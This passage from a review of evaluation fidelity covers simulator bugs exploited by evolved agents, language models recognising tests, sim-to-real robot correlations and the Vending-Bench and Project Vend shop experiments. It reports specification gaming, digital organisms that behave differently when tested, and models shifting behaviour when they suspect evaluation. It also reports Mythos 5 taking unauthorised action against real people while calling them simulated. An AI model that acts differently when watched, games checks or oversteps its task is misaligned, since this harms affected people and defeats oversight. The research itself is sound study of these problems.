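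These reports are informal, but they agree, and they make the Atari 2600 version the most likely source of the behaviour. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, told the BBC that he doubted the arcade version would behave this way (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). In a 2020 forum post, a user proposed a cause but had not tested it. The timer that ends the level sits in memory directly after a list of the positions of falling objects. If an enemy moves one row too far, the program may keep overwriting the timer with the enemy's position, so the timer never reaches zero.

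If the player's console report is right, there was no fidelity gap between Stella and the cartridge. The score is then a genuine Atari 2600 score, though it is weak evidence of how well the network plays the rest of the game. The cartridge is itself a copy of the arcade game, so for someone interested in the arcade version, the bug is probably a fidelity gap.

### Aircraft brakes and vibrating robots

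Simulated physics offers clearer cases. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums, and the software controlled the pressure on the drums. A good solution had to put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

The search found controllers that produced an enormous force. The force value was too large for its allotted memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress and gave a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same force would have been disastrous. Feldt became suspicious because he had expected the search to take many generations, yet nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the search algorithm, so he then examined the simulator.

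Another simulator saved computing time by updating small robots less often than large ones. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them the longest interval between updates. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between updates, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong force. This gave the robots energy that had no physical source, and they vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size of a robot, increased damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its interval. The fault is obvious in a video but would not show in a distance score, which would record only that the robot was fast.

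### Organisms that played dead

Even very simple programs can evolve to behave differently in a test. Ofria, another contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, his system measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent.

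Copying speeds still rose because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. This helped, but certain organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

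### What gives a test away to a language model

A language model can recognise a test it has never encountered because its training data includes a lot of text about how tests and real workplaces look. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid formats, such as multiple-choice questions, and familiar benchmarks among the cues that reveal a test.

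Flaws in the copy can also give agents clues that they are in a test. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated life-support system. Some noticed that the sensors' timestamps started from zero and that the crew had placeholder names. One identified the simulation program from its sensor names. Another read files outside its workspace, found material labelled as part of a test, and refused to act on it. The researchers replaced the names, hid the program's conventions and made each tool call advance the clock slightly. Across 672 later episodes, only three of the agents' reports contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and none of the three claimed that the agent was in a simulation. Agents wrote about being in a simulation far less than before, but an agent can suspect this without reporting it.

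Making the clock advance with each call can give agents a new cue that they are in a simulation. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents weigh honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, agents recognised the simulation mainly by noticing this clock behaviour. *Trilemma* labels these agents separately from those that suspect an evaluation. The distinction is useful because an agent that thinks its actions have no real effects may behave worse than it would in the original environment, while one that thinks it is being checked may behave better.

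In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate a model's awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as from implausible tool results, from awareness that comes from the task. Better copies can reduce only the first kind, because a model that receives an unusually sensitive request may reasonably suspect a test however realistic the files look. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion does no harm if the request would also arouse it in real use.

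### How often models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared real ChatGPT conversations with standard tests. GPT-5.2 produced the answers in both. They then used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to judge whether each record came from a test and to look for signs of test awareness in the reasoning.

| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
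|---|---|---|
| Judge calls the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses the oversight process | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

The judge was just as successful with capability tests, including SWE-bench, which runs real software. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so a more accurate container would probably have made little difference. Williams and colleagues got much closer to normal use by removing the last answer from real conversations and having the model write a new one. All three rates were then within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

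In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a more varied set of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one; guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers outscored its predecessors.

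Models mention unprompted that they suspect a test much less often than they identify one when asked. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, which simulated research work inside an AI company, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 17.1 percent of cases with reasoning and 12.7 percent without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3 and 26.5 percent.

### When recognition changes behaviour

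A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which compliance differed by more than 1 percent between apparent tests and apparent real use in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing statements of test awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But it also cites another in which such changes affected how often models took covert actions.

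Anthropic's experiments on its own models also support the view that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the company found features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, several of them linked to fake or suspicious content. It then suppressed some of these features. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that suppressing the model's awareness made it more likely to misbehave in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a narrower effect for that model, which cooperated more with human misuse but showed little change in deception and power-seeking. Such interventions are better evidence than a correlation, although suppressing a feature may affect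 more than the model's belief about testing.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system card, which Simon Willison quotes, explains that the model often said it was being tested, and that the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent real extreme situations. The decision was reasonable, but it does not show how much the model's behaviour had changed.

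The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models that mentioned a test complied with 57.3 percent of requests when they described it as a test of capability and 25.2 percent when they described it as a test of safety. The researchers then inserted such descriptions into reasoning that had contained none. All six safety descriptions raised compliance, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five capability descriptions lowered it. The researchers call the link causal, but the inserted text had the opposite effect to what the first comparison suggests. The first result may instead arise because models already inclined to refuse are more likely to call the request a safety test.

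Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often they recognised the simulation and how often they suspected an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 percent and the others in less than 10 percent. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, and it took the most serious unauthorised action in 60 percent. Later Anthropic models took that action in 1 percent of runs or fewer, but they suspected an alignment test much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether those models are better behaved or only better at spotting the test.

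### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

Agents can also mistake the real world for a copy. In a security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people outside the test while describing them as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person concerned was real. Once they had added about four, the model's answer, when they asked it separately, was usually that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it went ahead in every run they observed. When they also explicitly told it not to, it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

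These results make it doubtful that the model behaved this way because it was sincerely mistaken about the setting. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that it reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, and note that its clearly invalid arguments were all for the view that the person was simulated. The follow-up was also a simulation, which may have affected the results. But an evaluator should not dismiss bad behaviour in a copy just because the model said nothing there was real.

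### Reading transcripts

Watching or reading what an agent did is the simplest check, and it exposed the bug in Q*bert. It can also show that an agent did nothing wrong. In Souly and colleagues' study, an automatic grader flagged some runs as sabotage of safety research, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than it could.

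Transcripts are less reliable for measuring awareness. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and many developers hide part or all of their models' reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned testing in Souly and colleagues' scenarios, but they couldn't see its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs. When asked afterwards, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers, though the question may have prompted some of those. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes choosing case studies in which the model never said it was in a test, and accepts that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

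Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models, and for all six the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This method doesn't require asking the model anything, but a classifier may be detecting the format of the prompt rather than a belief that the model acts on.

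### Replaying high scores

Running a winning strategy in the original, or in a second implementation, helps locate a fault. A player reproduced the Q*bert bug on a console, so the emulator was probably not at fault. A second simulator that stored larger numbers would have shown the enormous force on Feldt's aircraft.

A replay of a memorised Atari sequence can fail after a tiny change in timing even if the emulator is accurate, so it is safer to recreate the situation just before the points arrive and try several times from there. A successful replay in a second implementation is also weak evidence if both implementations share code or a specification. Some faults need a deliberate search. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes one that no failing test revealed and that the researchers found only by auditing their sandbox.

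### Asking judges to spot the copy

Some evaluators ask a language model to rate a scenario's realism. The scale in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) runs from 1, for a cartoonish scenario, to 10, for one with no obvious signs of a test. A company called "Tech Company" or an overly convenient coincidence would lower the score to between 4 and 6. The model can find crude mistakes this way, but it compares the scenario only with its own idea of reality.

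Comparing test records with real ones is a stronger check. Souly and colleagues rebuilt Claude Code's tools and message patterns and had a language model play the user and supply the tool results. They ran this simulation on ordinary coding tasks drawn from their institute's own use of Claude Code. Judge models then tried to pick the test from pairs of one simulated and one real record. The best judge was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. But every judge picked out the test more easily when the simulated record came from a scenario that offered a chance to sabotage research.

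Williams and colleagues ran a similar contest on coding work by OpenAI's employees. GPT-5.4 simulated the tool results, and a judge based on the same model tried to pick the real record. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. They had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different or stronger judge might still find a difference.

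The choice of records and questions can bias these tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge one another's records of real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's records the least test-like, and the identity of the model that wrote a record explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores. If the real records come from Claude and the test records from GPT, a judge may be detecting which model wrote each record rather than whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues recommend taking real records from the same family of models as the judge. In their study, questions chosen for one model could also understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the 0.13 gap between the best and worst models.

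## Whether scores in the copy predict scores in the original

Agents may score differently in the copy than in the original, even if judges can't tell test records from real ones. To check, an evaluator has to run the same agents in both. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where a policy that controls a simulated robot can usually control the physical one too.

### Measuring agreement

The invented example below shows how errors in a copy's scores and errors in its ranking of agents can occur separately. Five agents attempt the same tasks in an original and in four copies, and each score is a success rate in percent.

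| Agent | Original | Hard copy | Easy copy | Copy that swaps A and B | Copy that swaps B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 95 | 76 | 80 |
| B | 76 | 38 | 94 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 93 | 50 | 76 |
| D | 46 | 23 | 92 | 46 | 46 |
| E | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 54.4 | 27.2 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
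| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.104 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the agents lie to a straight line on a graph of copy scores x against original scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The hard copy halves every score, which keeps the relationship linear, so its Pearson correlation with the original is 1. The easy copy's is 0.81 because four agents have similar scores near the top, even though they are in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the agents' ranks, so it doesn't depend on how far apart their scores are. Swapping A and B, which are 4 points apart in the original, lowers it as much as swapping B and C, which are 26 points apart.

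Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take the margin into account. For each agent i, it looks at every agent j that the copy places on the wrong side of i, and takes the largest gap between their original scores. It then averages these gaps over all N agents:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

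With success rates on a scale from 0 to 1, swapping A and B gives an MMRV of (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.016, and swapping B and C gives 0.104. Lower is better, but MMRV can also be low because the agents scored close together in the original. If all five were within 2 percentage points of one another there, MMRV couldn't exceed 0.02 even if the copy reversed their order. The hard copy gets a perfect result on all three measures even though its scores differ from the original's, so a study should also report the average difference in scores.

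### Sliding along walls in Habitat

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether results in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, hold on a physical robot. LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, was given the distance and direction to a goal and had to stop within 20 centimetres of it. The team arranged cardboard boxes as obstacles in three layouts in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, and made a 3D scan of each layout for the simulator.

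Nine navigation models, all trained only in simulation, made the same five trips in each layout. They made each trip three times, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in Habitat. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public contest, the Pearson correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. A path score, which gives successful trips more credit for shorter routes, had a correlation of 0.603.

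Much of the problem came from how the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. The real LoCoBot stops when it bumps into something, but the simulated robot slid along the obstacle, and models had learned to use this sliding to shorten their paths. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around a corner could be measured as if the robot had gone through the wall.

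Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with and without sliding, at 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match to reality had no sliding and no movement error:

| Measure | Contest settings | Retuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
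| Average path score (0.57 on the robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The contest settings had no movement error either, so turning off sliding accounts for the whole improvement. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their movement errors, which came from measurements of LoCoBot, didn't reflect conditions in the room.

The model that was best on the robot also had the highest path score in both versions of the simulator. It led by 0.06 without sliding but by only 0.01 with sliding, so choosing it based on the version with sliding would have been partly luck.

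The published scores don't fully support the claim by Kadian and colleagues that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in reality. Three of the nine models had trained with sliding. When the team turned sliding off in scans of other buildings, the average path score of these three fell from 0.61 to 0.34, while the average of the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46. This is good evidence that the three relied more on sliding. But on the robot they averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the other six, perhaps because an open room with a few boxes offers little opportunity to slide. A later study, *Out of the Box* (2021), did find that robots tended to get stuck when they tried to repeat the sliding they had learned in Habitat.

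### Robot arms in SIMPLER

Manipulating objects is harder to simulate than driving around them, because a slightly wrong grip can change the rest of the task. Li, Hsu and colleagues extended the paired test to such tasks by building SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robot arms. Their policies were trained on data from real robots so, unlike Kadian and colleagues' models, they could not have learned the simulator's faults.

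The team replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. To match the appearance, they placed photographs of the real background behind the scene and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

Six policies attempted three kinds of task with Google's robot: picking up a drinks can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV averaged 0.056. When the team varied the scene's appearance at random instead of matching it to reality, the averages worsened to 0.778 and 0.143.

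Making one part of the scene more realistic could also make the ranking worse. For three policies on the drawer tasks, the ranking error (MMRV) was 0.087 without visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer, and fell to 0.050 only when the arm matched too. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies within an image disrupt the policies. With only three policies, though, swapping the order of one pair can produce differences this large.

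The most persuasive result is a prediction the team made in simulation and then checked on the real arm. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3 percent of the time with one of the matched arms. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's, as the simulation had predicted.

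The correlation of 0.924 is less impressive than it looks, because three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training: the beginning, 15 percent of the way through, and the end. Almost any working simulator should rank a fully trained model above a barely trained one.

### When other teams test a simulator

SIMPLER was less accurate when other researchers tested it. *AutoEval* (2025) compared it with a real robot arm, using six policies and 50 attempts per policy at each task. Results for opening a drawer matched well, but SIMPLER's accuracy depended on the policy. One policy, Open-π0, did very poorly at putting a plastic aubergine into a sink in simulation but often succeeded in reality.

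*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on five newer policies and up to nine tabletop tasks, with changes to the lighting, layout, instructions or objects. The average results were:

| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
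| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's correlation may be lower because the policies were newer, or because the robot and tasks were also different. The real results are also noisy. Each policy had five real attempts per task under each type of change, or about 45 across nine tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for a success rate near 50 percent. With five policies, a random ranking would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

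In the same study, briefly training the policies on examples from REALM before testing them there raised the rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten examples per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes hurt the policies most. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulator. The choice of ten needs checking on other policies, since it came from results for the same five.

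*SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 for its own simulated scenes. On the same policies, it reports a correlation more than 0.59 lower (at most about 0.32) for PolaRiS, an earlier system. This comparison may be unfair to PolaRiS, which works better after policies have trained briefly on its data. Developers can adjust a simulator until it fits their own policies, while a competing team has less reason to tune it well. A test by a team with no simulator of its own would be the most credible.

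AutoEval avoids the copy by automating tests on the real robot. One model judges whether an attempt succeeded, and another controls the arm to put everything back. The system ran about 850 attempts in a day and needed human help three times. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run tests.

### Video models as simulators

A physics simulator needs a 3D model of every object. A learned video simulator instead starts from a photograph and predicts the next images from the robot's actions. The policy takes those images as input and outputs more actions, and the cycle repeats.

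Google DeepMind's robotics team tested this method in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with more than 1,600 real trials. For eight versions of one policy, the simulator predicted the ranking well but underestimated the success rates. When the team edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt the best policy's performance most.

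Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. But the team also found dangerous behaviour in the simulator that they later reproduced on the robot with props. For example, when told to close a laptop, the robot closed it without first removing a pair of scissors.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the highest published correlation. They ran eight policies from the opening images of real robot trials and compared 4,186 simulated episodes with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real results. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the rank correlation 0.970. The rank correlation fell to 0.922 when the judge gave only a pass or a fail instead of a mark from 0 to 5 for progress. With partial marks, a policy keeps credit for what it achieved before the simulated video went wrong.

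A further experiment makes the 0.989 harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine, and the results still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. They see this as a sign that the method could test robots for such places, but they tested no robot in a real spacecraft or mine. The result may show only that some of the eight policies are so much better than others that they rank higher almost anywhere. If so, a high correlation is easier to achieve and is weaker evidence of fidelity.

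Learned simulators can also score unusual behaviour too highly. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its simulator underestimated policies whose actions resembled the training data and overestimated those whose actions did not. This error could rank an erratic policy above a reliable one.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench and Project Vend are a well-known pairing for language agents. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Formulas determine how much customers buy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 finished with an average of about $1,570 over five runs, though it did far worse in its weakest run.

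In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the same model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Several of its failures had no counterpart in the simulation:

- Customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods over Slack. Vending-Bench's customers could only buy or not buy.
- After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, the agent stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost.
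- It told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
- It charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from a nearby fridge.

Another failure in the office did have a counterpart in Vending-Bench. The office agent claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Agents in Vending-Bench also sometimes lost touch with their situation, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

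The pair shows that a profit in the simulation didn't guarantee one in the office, and it identifies features that a better simulation should include. It can't show whether agents that do better in one setting also do better in the other, because it covers only one agent. Two agents wouldn't be enough either, since the Pearson correlation between their scores in the two settings would always be 1 or −1 unless they tied in one of them. There was also only one office run, and its products and tools differed from those in the simulation. Newer models ran the shop more profitably in a later phase, but they also had better tools, so their results don't provide a second pair comparable to the first.

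### How a high correlation can mislead

Most studies compare few agents. If a study finds a correlation of 0.9, the usual 95 percent confidence interval depends heavily on their number:

| Agents | Interval around a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

The same calculation gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.97 for Kadian and colleagues' correlation of 0.844, which came from nine models. The formula assumes that the agents are independent, but versions of one model are not, so the true interval for them is probably wider. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives a more extreme example, RobotArena ∞, which was compared with real robots on one task with three policies. Chance alone would put three policies in the right order one time in six.

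When agents have similar success rates, noise can hide a close match between the copy and the original. Suppose each agent makes 100 independent attempts in each setting and succeeds about half the time, so each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, scores in even a perfect copy will have a correlation of about 0.8 with scores in the original, since 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.26.

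Combining results from different tasks can inflate the correlation between scores in the copy and the original. *H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, calculates this correlation over 16 method-task pairs. For example, two agents might score 90 and 80 percent on an easy task in the original, and 20 and 10 percent on a hard one. If the copy swaps their scores on both tasks, the correlation over the four pairs is still 0.96, even though the copy ranks the worse agent first on both tasks. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV, which it calculates within each task and which would expose this error.

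Tuning can also create false confidence. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models they used to calculate the final correlation. Their main change had a clear physical justification, so it probably helps with other models too. A later paper, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), adopted it. But a search over many settings with no physical justification could easily find one that fits nine models by chance.

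A correlation may also break down as agents improve. Like the transfer tests of rewritten games, a study of weak agents can miss faults in the copy that only stronger agents encounter, such as sliding along walls. Strong agents may also all score near 100 percent in the copy, as they did in Habitat, even if their scores in the original differ. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn higher simulated scores into real improvements. Developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best in a copy will tend to select agents that benefit from any such difference.

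### A validation study for tools and websites

The paired web comparisons described earlier covered at most four agents. Terminal-Bench's ranking of 19 agents remained stable after its repairs, but this was a comparison between two versions of a copy, not between a copy and the original. A convincing study of a web or tool benchmark might use 20 agents of widely varying ability from several developers.

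In a validation study, researchers first have to decide what counts as an agent. According to Zhu and colleagues, comparing models requires the same prompts, memory and handling of tool calls for every model, while comparing complete products lets each developer choose its own. In either case, the same version of the agent must run on both the copy and the original. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the agent software.

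Every agent should attempt the same tasks in the copy and the original, with matching starting data and the same grading rules. A hundred tasks with three attempts each would give 300 runs per agent in each setting, or 12,000 runs in total for 20 agents. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so two agents need to differ by about 8 points for the study to rank them with confidence. Alternating between copy and original would keep changes to the live site from affecting only some of the agents.

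Researchers also need to record why runs fail. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter can reject a request before the model answers, which would count as the model's failure in a simple score. Bot detection on a live site can also block a run and make the model appear to have failed. The study should report results with and without blocked runs.

The analysis should compare the original with itself by splitting its repeated runs into two groups. If those groups correlate at only 0.85, no copy can be expected to correlate with the original much more strongly. The report should give confidence intervals for the correlations, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) and average difference, calculated by repeatedly resampling both agents and tasks. If the developers claim that scores are interchangeable, they also need an equivalence test, such as two one-sided tests (TOST).

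If the developers adjust the copy to improve the match, they should use some of the agents, perhaps 12, to guide the adjustments and calculate the final correlation with the other eight. A correlation based on eight agents has a wide confidence interval, so more agents would be better. They should also repeat a smaller version of the study when much stronger models appear.

An evaluator who wants to know one agent's real success rate can combine many cheap runs with a few expensive ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed such a method for robots. In its simplest form:

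estimate = average score in the copy + average of (original − copy) over the paired runs

Suppose a booking agent succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 runs on a copied site. On 50 other randomly chosen tasks, it succeeds 64 percent of the time on the copy and 48 percent on the live site. Subtracting this 16-point gap from 70 percent gives an estimated live success rate of 54 percent.

In robot experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials when they also used a simulator. The saving depends on whether the copy and the original give the same result on the same task. If results vary equally in both and the copy has very many runs, a simple combination of copy and live runs improves on live runs alone only when the correlation between paired results exceeds 0.5. A copy below that threshold can still rank agents well, because averaging over many tasks removes much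 of the noise.
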